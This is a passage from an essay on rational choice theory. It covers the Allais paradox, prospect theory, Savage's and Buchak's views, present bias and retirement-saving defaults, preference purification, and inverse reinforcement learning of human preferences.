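The weights allow someone to choose both A and D. In a formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, the 1 per cent chance of getting nothing from B counts as almost 9 per cent. In the second question, chances of 10 and 11 per cent count as 18.6 and 19.5 per cent. A person with these weights chooses A if she values 500 million less than 1.47 times as much as 100 million, and D if she values it more than 1.05 times as much. If she values it 1.3 times as much, she chooses both A and D.

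For small sums, a prize five times as large might be worth about four times as much. The same weights then predict B and D, a consistent pair. Gneezy and colleagues point out that prospect theory and its main rivals all allow the Allais pattern to become more common as the stakes rise. This is a success for these theories, but adjustable weights also let a theory fit many patterns that expected utility theory rules out.

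Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested such theories on a much larger scale in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They collected people's choices online between nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles. They then used a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit data, to find the utility curve that best fit these choices under expected utility theory, rather than guessing its shape. They did the same for prospect theory and for progressively less restrictive theories. Prospect theory predicted the choices better than expected utility theory. A network with almost no restrictions did better still, but only when it had a large amount of data.

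The researchers also found a model that was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network and much easier to understand. It has two utility curves and two sets of decision weights, and the pair of gambles on offer determines how much each counts. The value of a gamble therefore depends partly on what it is compared with, which violates context-independence. The result may not hold in other settings. Tobias Thomas and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on these choices transferred poorly to laboratory experiments, apparently because the online participants had chosen more randomly.

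Marcel Binz and colleagues studied more than gambles in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with a language model, a program trained to predict text, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, the resulting model, Centaur, predicts the participant's next choice. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or gave it a new kind of task.

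Critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer, and found that Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. Centaur may therefore have learned regularities in the transcripts without understanding the tasks. This is a serious objection to using it to explain behaviour and a reason to be cautious about its predictions in unfamiliar settings, but it matters less if the only aim is to predict the next choice in a familiar task.

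Milton Friedman judged theories by their predictions. By that standard, economists should prefer a learned model to expected utility theory wherever they have enough data to train one. But even a perfect predictor of Allais's two choices would not show which options people should take.

### How Savage corrected himself

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, answered Allais's questions in 1952 and made both common choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he admits that he still found them attractive. He then describes how he changed his mind by imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

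| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | Nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | 100 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 500 million | Nothing |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Savage therefore considered only the first eleven tickets, where A is the same as C and B is the same as D. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain fortune for ten chances in eleven of a fortune five times as large. He would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He concluded that he had corrected an error.

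If a block accelerates down a slope at less than g sin θ, a physicist corrects the prediction. When Savage found that his choices violated the independence axiom, he corrected the choices, because he treated the axiom as an ideal in the sense of a standard that they should meet. A frictionless plane is ideal only in being simpler than a real one, and nobody thinks that a rough plane ought to be smoother.

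He could not tell from the axiom alone which answer to change. Choosing B and D would have been as consistent as choosing A and C, so he needed his own preference about the first eleven tickets to decide between them. Thoma makes a related point about people with vague preferences. Even if such a person ought to have precise preferences, it doesn't follow that there is one particular set she ought to have.

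Other people have not found the argument as persuasive as Savage did. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments against the answers they had chosen, and violations of the axiom persisted. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022), however, let people pick general rules for a computer to apply to their choices. The participants then chose between lotteries, saw where their choices conflicted with their rules, and could change either. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that people often regard their violations as mistakes.

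Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and found good evidence of this for transitivity, but not for independence. In an online version of the experiment, 75 per cent of people picked the independence axiom as a rule and 25 per cent picked a rule designed as its opposite. When their lottery choices broke the rule they had picked, they changed 31 per cent of those choices to fit it, and the rate was the same for both rules. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of such a complicated axiom even when somebody points them out. If so, the result doesn't show that people reject the axiom, and those who picked it as a rule may not have understood it.

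### Norms and conveniences

Someone can agree with Savage about independence without treating every assumption of expected utility theory as a standard to meet. The philosopher Mark Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many supposed norms of rationality are merely idealisations made for convenience. He compares them to the assumptions that a fluid cannot be compressed, that a population grows at a constant rate, and that the gravity of distant bodies can be ignored.

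Completeness seems to be an idealisation rather than a norm. Someone who cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda has not obviously made a mistake, and inventing a ranking would not obviously be an improvement. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, reach the same conclusion about completeness and about continuity, another axiom. Continuity requires that if someone prefers a first outcome to a second and the second to a third, there is some exact probability at which she is indifferent between the second outcome and a gamble on the other two. They think this attributes implausibly fine-grained preferences to people, and that theorists assume it for mathematical convenience. Of the four axioms they consider, only transitivity can confidently be called a norm, and independence is disputed. Roussos (2021), in *Normative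 Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues similarly about degrees of belief, comparing the assumption that a person has an exact degree of belief in every proposition to the frictionless plane.

If exact utilities are only a convenience, we can check how much the exactness matters. In the walker's two possible sets of utilities, carrying the umbrella was worth a half and a third, on a scale from 0 for getting wet to 1 for walking dry with her hands free. Suppose her real preferences are no more precise than that range. When the chance of rain is 75 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.25, so she should take it on either set of utilities. At 30 per cent, leaving it is worth 0.7, so she should leave it. At 60 per cent, leaving it is worth 0.4, which lies between a third and a half, so any recommendation depends on an exact number that she doesn't have and that the modeller supplied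 for convenience.

### How a false model can give good advice

Beck and Jahn ask how a model that misdescribes people can give them a reason to do anything. The first of the two answers they consider is that a model works like an argument. The argument "You ought to live healthily, and you can't do so without exercise, so you ought to exercise" has one premise about what someone ought to do and one about the facts. In the model, a norm such as transitivity is the first kind of premise, and simplifying assumptions such as continuity are the second.

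Factual premises have to be true, but the simplifying assumptions are false. A defender could reply that they are close enough to the truth. As with the frictionless plane, how close they need to be depends on what the model is for, and this one is for giving correct advice. Beck and Jahn conclude that we would have to know whether the model's advice was correct before we could trust it, and then we would hardly need the model. They also doubt that varying the assumptions can solve the problem, because some of the advice will change and we would have to know which advice ought to stay the same. This seems too pessimistic about the walker. She can see that the verdict at 75 per cent is the same throughout the range without already knowing that it is correct. However, she is testing only the assumption that her utilities are exact, and she takes the rest of the theory for granted.

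Beck and Jahn prefer the second answer, that a model extends judgements people have already justified in some other way. They give the example of a student who has firm opinions about many choices and finds that these opinions fit expected utility theory. When she is unsure about another choice, she has some reason to follow the theory, because its result fits the pattern of her other judgements. The false assumptions do no harm here, since they are used only to capture that pattern. Beck and Jahn accept that this is fairly weak guidance.

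It is especially weak for Allais's questions. If the student is sure about A and equally sure about D, the theory doesn't fit the judgements it is supposed to extend. Beck and Jahn leave open whether a model could ever give her a reason to overrule a firm judgement. Savage thought he had such a reason.

The philosopher Paul Weirich (2018) hopes to make the standard itself more realistic. In *Change in the Decision Sciences*, he compares this to replacing Boyle's law with a more general law that lets the temperature vary but keeps the tendency of pressure to fall as volume grows. In his first model of choice, an agent who knows everything relevant and can think without effort should choose the option with the highest utility. If she does not know what will happen, she should maximise expected utility, a rule that reduces to the first when she is certain.

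Weirich then limits how many considerations the agent can weigh without effort. He argues that she can still meet the same standard by ignoring whatever her options have in common. For example, a man choosing between two jobs can leave out his happy childhood, because it adds the same amount to the value of each job and cannot change how they rank.

Weirich also excuses real people who fail to maximise utility because they can't identify the best option or because finding it isn't worth the effort. His model removes these excuses, so its idealised agents are irrational if they fail. Excusing real people is sensible because their ability to calculate is limited, and it may cover someone who answers Allais's questions in a hurry. But it doesn't settle the case of a person who studies the table of tickets, understands it, and still wants A and D. Physicists could test the more general gas law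 by heating a gas, but Weirich has to justify each new version of his model by principles of rationality, and this person disputes one of those principles.

### A theory that permits both choices

Lara Buchak defends people who make the Allais choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person may care about how an option's possible outcomes are spread out, as well as how good and how likely each one is. In her view, it can be rational to give special importance to the worst that could happen, or to the best.

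Her formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For option B this gives

value of B = r(0.99) × u(100) + r(0.10) × [u(500) − u(100)]

If r(p) is p, the result is expected utility. A cautious person's r(p) is lower than p, for example p². Suppose she has this r and values 500 million twice as much as 100 million, so that u(100) is 1 and u(500) is 2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so she chooses A. C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02, so she chooses D. The mathematics closely resembles that of the 1992 version of prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman offered their weights as a description of how people choose, whereas Buchak offers hers as part of what a rational person may care about.

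Defenders of expected utility theory reply that a dealer can exploit this woman. Suppose she owns B. She prefers A, so she pays the dealer a thousand francs to swap B for A. The dealer draws a ticket and tells her only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she receives 100 million, as she would have with B, and has lost her thousand francs. If it is, she now has 100 million for certain, but the dealer offers to exchange it for the gamble from B, a ten in eleven chance of 500 million. By her own formula the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she pays another thousand francs to swap back. Whichever ticket is drawn, she ends up with what B would have given her, minus the fees.

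A person who preferred the certain 100 million at that point would avoid this trap, but the dealer could exploit her with C and D instead. She would pay to exchange C for D, then pay again to swap back if the ticket was one of the first eleven. Whichever option she prefers on those tickets, that preference conflicts with one of her original choices.

She can avoid the loss in at least two ways. If she foresees that she will swap back, she can refuse the first trade, but then she keeps B, which she likes less than A. Or she can exchange B for A and stick to her plan when the dealer makes his second offer, but then she turns down something she wants at the time. An expected utility maximiser has neither problem, because learning that the ticket is one of the first eleven never reverses the maximiser's ranking. This is an advantage of expected utility theory, but it doesn't prove that the woman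 is irrational. She may reasonably think that a plan that protects her from ending up with nothing is worth some self-control.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind, including completeness, which Colyvan's view would treat as a convenience. Suppose a man cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even if the Paris salary falls slightly. He might exchange the Paris job for the Rome job, and then exchange that for the Paris job at the lower salary, without acting against a preference. But he need not make either exchange, and he can avoid the loss by remembering what he gave up. The argument gives him a reason to be careful, but it does not seem to show that he must rank all his options.

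### A faulty model or a faulty chooser

When a forecaster using expected utility theory finds that people choose A and D, her model is wrong. If she had used it to predict how the students in Nairobi would choose, she would have to change the theory or accept the error. She could not sensibly complain that the students should have chosen differently.

An adviser who uses the theory as a standard can't treat every departure from it the same way. If his client has no exact figure for the value of a comfortable old age, she has no duty to supply one, though the model requires it. If she chose A and D because she misread the percentages, she made a mistake she would probably be glad to correct. But if she has studied the tickets and knows about the dealer, and still wants both, he can call her irrational only by defending the independence axiom against Buchak, and her choices don't settle that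 dispute. Even if he wins it, he still has to find out whether she should give up A or D, and she may lack the settled preference about the first eleven tickets that Savage had.

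## The retirement saver: reconstructing what people would choose without mistakes

Savage knew what he wanted if the winning ticket was one of the first eleven, so he knew which of his two answers to correct. Many employees seem to have no such settled preference about saving for retirement, because what they choose depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. Some economists try to help them by working out what they would choose if they made no mistakes, a method called preference purification.

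### Saving by doing nothing

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or make a phone call. From that date, the company automatically enrolled new hires and put 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk fund, but these employees could leave or change the amount at any time.

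After three to 15 months in the job, 37 per cent of the employees hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86 per cent of those hired in the year after it. Participation in the lowest pay band for enrolment had been 13 per cent, but under automatic enrolment it was at least 80 per cent in every pay band. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same date, which could have skewed the comparison. But among employees who still had to sign up, about 49 per cent had joined after 15 to 27 months, whether or not they had faced the waiting period.

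The default also affected how much people saved. About three quarters of the automatically enrolled savers paid in 3 per cent, a rate that only about one in ten of the other savers chose. Madrian and Shea calculate that roughly one new employee in eight was paying 3 per cent but would have chosen a different rate without the default. The average contribution among savers fell from 7.4 per cent of pay to 4.4. But because many more employees were saving, the average over all employees, including those who paid nothing, rose from about 2.7 per cent to 3.8.

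Later research suggests the lasting effect is smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. (This is not the Choi who tested the Dutch adults.) They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before. The early studies' methods imply that such policies raise saving by 2.6 per cent of income, but the researchers' fullest estimate is 0.6 per cent.

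One reason for the difference is that employees who have to sign up gradually catch up. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows their participation rising from about 25 per cent after one month to 80 per cent after 20. Many employees also refuse the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 companies, only 43 per cent accepted the first one. Others change jobs before they are entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and leavers take 42 per cent of their balances as cash. Nine companies are a small sample, and Choi and colleagues assume that people who leave behave the same way in their next job, under the same kind of plan.

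At the company Madrian and Shea studied, the gap between 37 and 86 per cent means that about half of new employees would save under one default but not under the other. It is hard to infer from this what they wanted. They may have meant to act and kept putting it off, or they may have taken the default as advice from the company. Madrian and Shea think both happened. The employees may also have had good reason not to bother. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which joining, leaving or changing the contribution is as much trouble for an employee as losing $250. New employees may leave too soon to keep the employer's contributions, so it makes sense for them to accept the default for a while. If Choukhmane is right, many of those who stayed with the default made no mistake.

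### Present bias

The explanation that people put things off has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that Nora values money she receives today in full, but multiplies any later payoff by 0.6. If she can have $100 now or $120 in a month, the $120 is worth only $72 to her, so she takes the $100. If she can have $100 in a year or $120 in thirteen months, they are worth $60 and $72 to her, so she prefers the $120. But if she can choose again when the year is up, she will take the $100.

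Economists call this present bias, and the usual formula for it is

value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is the utility she gets now, u₁ the utility she gets in a month, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and applies once for each month of delay. The factor β applies once to everything that isn't immediate. Nora has a β of 0.6 and, to keep the sums simple, a δ of 1. Ordinary impatience alone would not make her change her mind. If β were 1, she would always be comparing 100 with 120δ, however far away the two dates were.

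Present bias can explain why she never joins the pension plan. Suppose filling in the form takes 10 units of effort that day and brings her 15 units of benefit in old age. Doing it today is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so she leaves it. Doing it next month is worth 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = 3, so she intends to do it then. When next month comes, the calculation is the same. If her employer enrols her automatically, the same reluctance to make an effort today can keep her in the plan. But once she changes jobs and can take the money in cash, present bias makes it tempting to spend, which fits the large withdrawals that Choi and colleagues found.

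### Correcting a choice or leaving it unranked

An economist who wants to purify Nora's preferences can treat β as the mistake, set it to 1, and leave δ unchanged. He then concludes that $120 in a month is better for her than $100 today. By this standard, which economists call the long-run criterion, she should wait for any sum above $100.

But the conflict between Nora's choices does not show which one is mistaken. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives an argument for each side. The first is that the choice she makes a year ahead may be the one to trust, because nothing is tempting her then. The second is that the choice she makes on the day may be the one to trust, because people fully appreciate a reward only when they can have it at once and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Someone who accepted the second argument would tell Nora to take the $100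 unless waiting would bring her more than $167.

Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't settle this, so they propose a rule that respects both. One option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. The adviser applies this rule regardless of circumstances that may affect her choice but don't change her options, such as when she decides or which option is the default.

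| Payment for waiting a month instead of taking $100 | Nora's choice on the day | Nora's choice a year ahead | Better option if β is a mistake | Better option by Bernheim and Rangel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $120 | $100 | Wait | Wait | Neither |
| $170 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The rule never ranks options in a circle, even if the person's choices between pairs form one. The stamp collector preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but she has to take something if a dealer offers her all three. If she takes A, she has chosen it when she could have had C, so the rule no longer ranks C above A, and the circle is broken. Taking B or C would break it at another point. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices must leave at least as many options unranked.

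However, the rule often cannot rank a person's options. If Nora stays in the pension plan when her employer enrols her and stays out when he doesn't, the rule ranks neither option as better for her. To let it rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel allow an adviser to discard some choices, such as those made when a person was confused or being manipulated, as long as he gives his reasons. This seems sensible if Nora misread the form. But if the adviser discards her choice of $100 because she made it under temptation, he again has to decide which of her two choices was the mistake.

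### Calculating somebody's purified preferences

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein did most to popularise purification, in a 2003 article and their book *Nudge* (2008). Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The manager has to put something there, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the arrangement that leaves customers better off "as judged by themselves". As Infante and colleagues point out, what customers actually choose changes with the arrangement, so this phrase has to mean what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. Thaler and Sunstein do not explain how the manager could find this out.

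A more exact method comes from medicine. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, consider professionals who must decide on a client's behalf, such as a doctor whose patient is unconscious. Suppose the patient once answered a survey about an operation that would either cure his condition or kill him. He said a 90 per cent chance of a cure would make the operation exactly as good as living with the condition. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility theory implies that the condition has a utility of 0.9.

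Bleichrodt and colleagues think that such answers are biased in the ways that prospect theory describes. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 90 per cent chance of a gain counts as about 0.71, a 10 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 0.17, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. If the patient took his present condition as the starting point, and u is its utility, his answer means that

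0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u

which gives u = 0.65. Now suppose that the surgeon can offer only an 80 per cent chance of a cure. The patient's answer implies that he would refuse, because 0.8 is less than 0.9. The corrected figure implies that the doctor should go ahead, because 0.8 is more than 0.65.

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend this correction only when nobody can talk the inconsistencies through with the person. Two standard ways of measuring utility usually give different results, but when they tested the correction, the difference disappeared. Similarly, the observer on the ramp got two values for gravity from two slopes, then only one once he added friction to his equations. The agreement is good evidence that Bleichrodt and colleagues have described how people answer such questions, but it doesn't show that giving extra weight to losses is a mistake. A man who wants a 90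 per cent chance before he risks his life may be accurately reporting how he feels about dying. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat the extra weight as an error because they accept expected utility theory as the standard, and that standard is disputed.

### An inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell households the same gas and electricity under different tariffs, and many people fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that these people would rather pay less, because ranking the tariffs by cost doesn't depend on anybody's psychology, whereas cake and fruit have no such independent ranking.

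To show what purification would need, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes either fruit or cake, whichever is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, he could apply it, but nothing in economics or the theory of rational choice shows that there is one. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he will still feel Joe's inclination towards the food at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by following it. His choice may therefore depend on the arrangement just as Joe's does, and the manager can't use it to decide what to put at the front.

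Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an inner rational agent in each of us, whose reasoning always produces a complete and consistent ranking. On this view, a psychological shell around the agent distorts the ranking before it can affect what we do. They object that economists have no psychological account of the inner agent and take its rationality for granted. A defender might identify the agent with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman called System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 probably evolved later, to support System 1, so we have little reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences on its own.

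The objection also applies to Nora. Self-control would let her carry out a decision to wait for the $120, but it wouldn't help her judge whether waiting was right.

Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification in his 2012 book, replied in 2016 that it requires no inner agent. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, reports Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for her, but sometimes binges and regrets it straight afterwards. Hausman thinks it is uncontroversial that she wouldn't binge if she were fully rational, and that we can see this from her concern, regret and knowledge without supposing that an inner agent has already worked it out. Infante and colleagues answered that the example makes sense only if there is an inner agent.

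Beck tries to end this stalemate by separating two ideas of rationality. In the procedural sense, a preference is rational if the person reached it by reasoning correctly, which does seem to require something in her that reasons correctly. In the structural sense, a person's attitudes are rational if they fit together, however she came by them. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes fit together but otherwise differ from hers as little as possible. For example, Aby intends to save for her retirement but has not signed up for her firm's plan. If she believes that signing up is necessary and up to her, her attitudes don't fit together. They would if she also intended to sign up, and we need not imagine an inner Aby who already has that intention.

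This avoids the inner agent but creates a problem that the inner agent would have solved. Aby would be just as consistent if she gave up her intention to save. Each repair changes one attitude, so neither version of her is obviously closer to the real Aby, yet only one of them wants a pension. Beck proposes to break such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health is good for them. He can do this because, like Hausman, he regards preferences as evidence of a person's welfare and doesn't think welfare consists in satisfying them. He would still let a consistent person's preferences outweigh the common knowledge. For example, if a woman's attitudes all fit together and she still wants a lot of cake, that is good evidence that cake is good for her.

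The tiebreaker is reasonable, but with it purification no longer relies only on a person's own attitudes. Thaler and Sunstein promised to make people better off by their own judgement. When Aby's attitudes are compatible with both saving and not saving, an adviser who chooses saving because pensions are generally good for people is relying on his judgement, not hers.

### Flats that nobody has ranked

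Thoma argues that the problem goes deeper than finding a tiebreaker. She asks us to imagine somebody looking for a flat. Flat A is small and far from nature but has a short commute and tasteful fixtures. Flat B is large and close to nature but has a long commute and tacky fixtures. The searcher prefers A after a tiresome journey to work, and B when the estate agent's office has beautiful landscapes on the wall. She agrees that neither the journey nor the pictures should affect her decision. She then considers three more flats:

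| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

She prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because E is larger still and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E, because C has a shorter commute and is even closer to nature. Each flat beats one of the others on two of the three criteria, so anyone who only counts advantages will have circular preferences.

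If the searcher had an inner rational agent, it would need a definite ranking of all five flats, and some of her choices would have to go against her own better judgement. Thoma accepts that this may sometimes happen, but she thinks it clearly doesn't always. The searcher may care about space, travel and nature without having an exact view of how much extra travelling a larger flat is worth. A single desire can also be vague, such as the desire for a tasteful flat. Replacing one ornate golden door handle will never turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, but replacing all the fixtures one by one will. Someone who makes both of the usual Allais choices may have equally unsettled attitudes to risk.

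Thoma grants the purifiers, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is the correct standard of rationality and that the searcher therefore ought to have precise, stable and consistent preferences. She thinks the best reason for this is the money pump, which here would be an estate agent who charges a fee for each change of mind. But she objects to concluding that, because the searcher ought to have precise preferences, economists can measure the searcher's welfare precisely. She calls this inference the precision fallacy.

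A simpler case shows the mistake. If a town has five equally good dentists, a man with toothache ought to go to one of them, but not to any particular one. In the same way, the searcher ought to settle on a ranking of the flats, but several rankings may fit her desires equally well. Until she settles on one, there may be no answer to whether A or B is better for her. There may still be none afterwards if she picked the ranking arbitrarily, just to stop going round in circles, because her underlying desires would be as vague as before.

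Thoma argues that there are no purified preferences to discover, which is a stronger claim than that they are hard to discover. If she is right, better surveys would not help. The 0.65 that the doctor calculated for his patient looks like a measurement of g, but the patient's own view of his condition may not have been precise to even one decimal place.

False precision can do harm, because an economist who decides that the searcher really prefers A may try to steer her away from B, though B would have suited her just as well. The extra precision also tends to come from the economist's own values. Thoma notes that writers on nudging usually assume that people really prefer the healthier of two foods, and she has argued elsewhere that methods like that of Bleichrodt and colleagues favour risk neutrality. There may be good reasons for siding with health, but an economist who does so is no longer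 simply deferring to people's own attitudes.

Some inconsistencies don't come from vagueness, and Thoma doesn't claim otherwise. If the searcher chose B because she misread the size of A, correcting the error would serve desires she already has. Thoma's argument also doesn't apply to methods that can leave options unranked. She recommends Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves A and B unranked if the searcher's preference changes with the pictures on the wall, but ranks any two flats that the searcher always puts in the same order. Thoma adds that this method can still guide policy, and that Bernheim and two co-authors have applied it to pension defaults. An economist can also avoid the objection by admitting that he is measuring something other than what people want. He could decide that a comfortable old age is good for people, and use this to choose between the rankings that their own attitudes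 allow. Thoma thinks that he should then say so openly, and that voters should control the standard he uses.

Nora's preferences may be vague. She could become consistent by always waiting for the $120 or by always taking the $100. If she regrets taking the $100 each time, and would gladly have let somebody stop her, her attitudes give some support to waiting. If she has no regrets and feels differently at different times, her preferences may not settle how much a month's delay matters, and setting β to 1 would be the economist's decision.

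### What a better-informed self would want

Purifiers mostly try to correct bad reasoning and weak self-control. Some philosophers also correct ignorance, by identifying what is good for a person with what she would want if she knew everything relevant. In the best-known version, Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him feel worse, or that clear liquids would help. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no errors of reasoning. What is good for the real Lonnie is what this ideal adviser would want him to want, rather than what the adviser would want for himself, because somebody who knows everything has different needs. For example, a fully informed Nora would have no use for a leaflet about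 pensions, but she might well want the real Nora to read one.

The ideal adviser is an idealisation, since nobody knows everything, but it does no harm in Lonnie's case. Once a doctor has told him two or three facts, he will want what his adviser would want him to want, and further facts are unlikely to change his mind about the milk.

Connie Rosati doubted in 1995 that this works for larger choices. An adviser for Derek, the would-be poet, would have to know what it is like to live as a poet and to work in an office. Rosati argued that to appreciate a life from the inside, a person may need the character and outlook that go with it. Nobody can have every such character at once, and acquiring one may make it impossible to appreciate another. Even if the adviser could live the lives one after the other, the order might matter, because someone who came to the office after years of poetry might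 find it duller than someone who started there. As Derek gained experience, he might therefore develop into different advisers depending on where he began. Like Thoma's searcher, he would then have several idealised selves and no basis for choosing between them.

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why an imaginary Lonnie's wants should have more authority than the real Lonnie's, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person. We usually prefer judgements made in good conditions because they are more accurate. A thermometer in the shade is a better guide to the temperature of the air than one in the sun, and the air has that temperature whatever the thermometer reads. Railton can't give this reason, because in his theory nothing is good for Lonnie independently of what some version of Lonnie wants, so there is nothing for the adviser to detect.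 Nor is it enough to reply that the theory would otherwise recommend the milk, because that would be adjusting the theory to fit the answers we already believe.

David Sobel replied in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) that people want things because of what they believe those things are like. Lonnie longs for milk because he falsely believes it will settle his stomach. If he knew the truth, he could judge the milk by his own concerns and by what it would really do. The same goes for the vegetarian who buys Parmesan because she doesn't know it is made with animal rennet. On this view, the informed desire has more authority because it is based on what the person will actually get.

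This seems a good answer to Enoch where the problem is ignorance. The company that Madrian and Shea studied added 50 cents to each dollar employees saved, up to 6 per cent of their pay, once they had worked there for a year. An employee who stays out of the plan because she has never heard of this is like Lonnie, and telling her about it helps her get what she already wants. But Sobel's answer doesn't support correcting Nora's choice between $100 today and $120 in a month. She already knows exactly what each option is, and more information about the money wouldn't settle how much a month's wait should count.

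## The noisily rational demonstrator: inferring wants from behaviour

A computer program that learns what people want by watching them needs a rule, set in advance, for which choices to treat as mistakes, whereas economists who purify preferences can decide case by case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action or outcome, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes a demonstrator's behaviour and infers which reward function would have produced it, using an assumed behavioural model of how the person's wants lead to actions.

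*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates the technique to revealed preference and distinguishes two of its uses. An engineer who wants a robot to drive like an expert doesn't care whether the inferred reward function captures the expert's motives, as long as the robot drives well. But if a robot is meant to help someone, its reward function has to capture what that person really wants, and one that merely reproduces her behaviour may be useless.

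### Doughnuts and salads

The simplest behavioural model assumes that people always take the option with the highest reward. A single lapse refutes it, so many programs assume noisy rationality instead:

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / (e^(βR(a)) + e^(βR(b)) + …)

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, R(a) is its reward, and the denominator has one term for each available option. The rationality parameter β (unrelated to the β of present bias) measures how reliably the person chooses what she wants. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. When actions have later consequences, R(a) is the total reward she can expect after taking a. Developers also use this formula to learn from people's ratings of AI answers.

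Suppose a man chooses the doughnut over the salad 80 per cent of the time. He chooses it four times as often as the salad, so the formula gives 4 = e^(β × gap), where the gap is the doughnut's reward minus the salad's. The gap is therefore (ln 4)/β, or about 1.39/β.

| Assumed β | Inferred gap | What he seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | The doughnut |
| 2 | 0.69 | The doughnut |
| −1 | −1.39 | The salad |

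A negative β means he tends to choose what he likes less. All three rows predict his choices equally well, no matter how many lunches the program observes.

Any positive β gives the same order, so a wrong value does no harm if we only want to know which he prefers. A wrong value matters more when we compare people. Suppose his wife takes the salad 75 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 1.10 if her β is 1. He cares more about having the doughnut than she does about having the salad if his β is also 1, but less if it is 2.

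### A diner who gives in

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman give the example of a man who sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If he had wanted a doughnut from the start, he would have gone to another branch of the same shop that was closer to where he set off.

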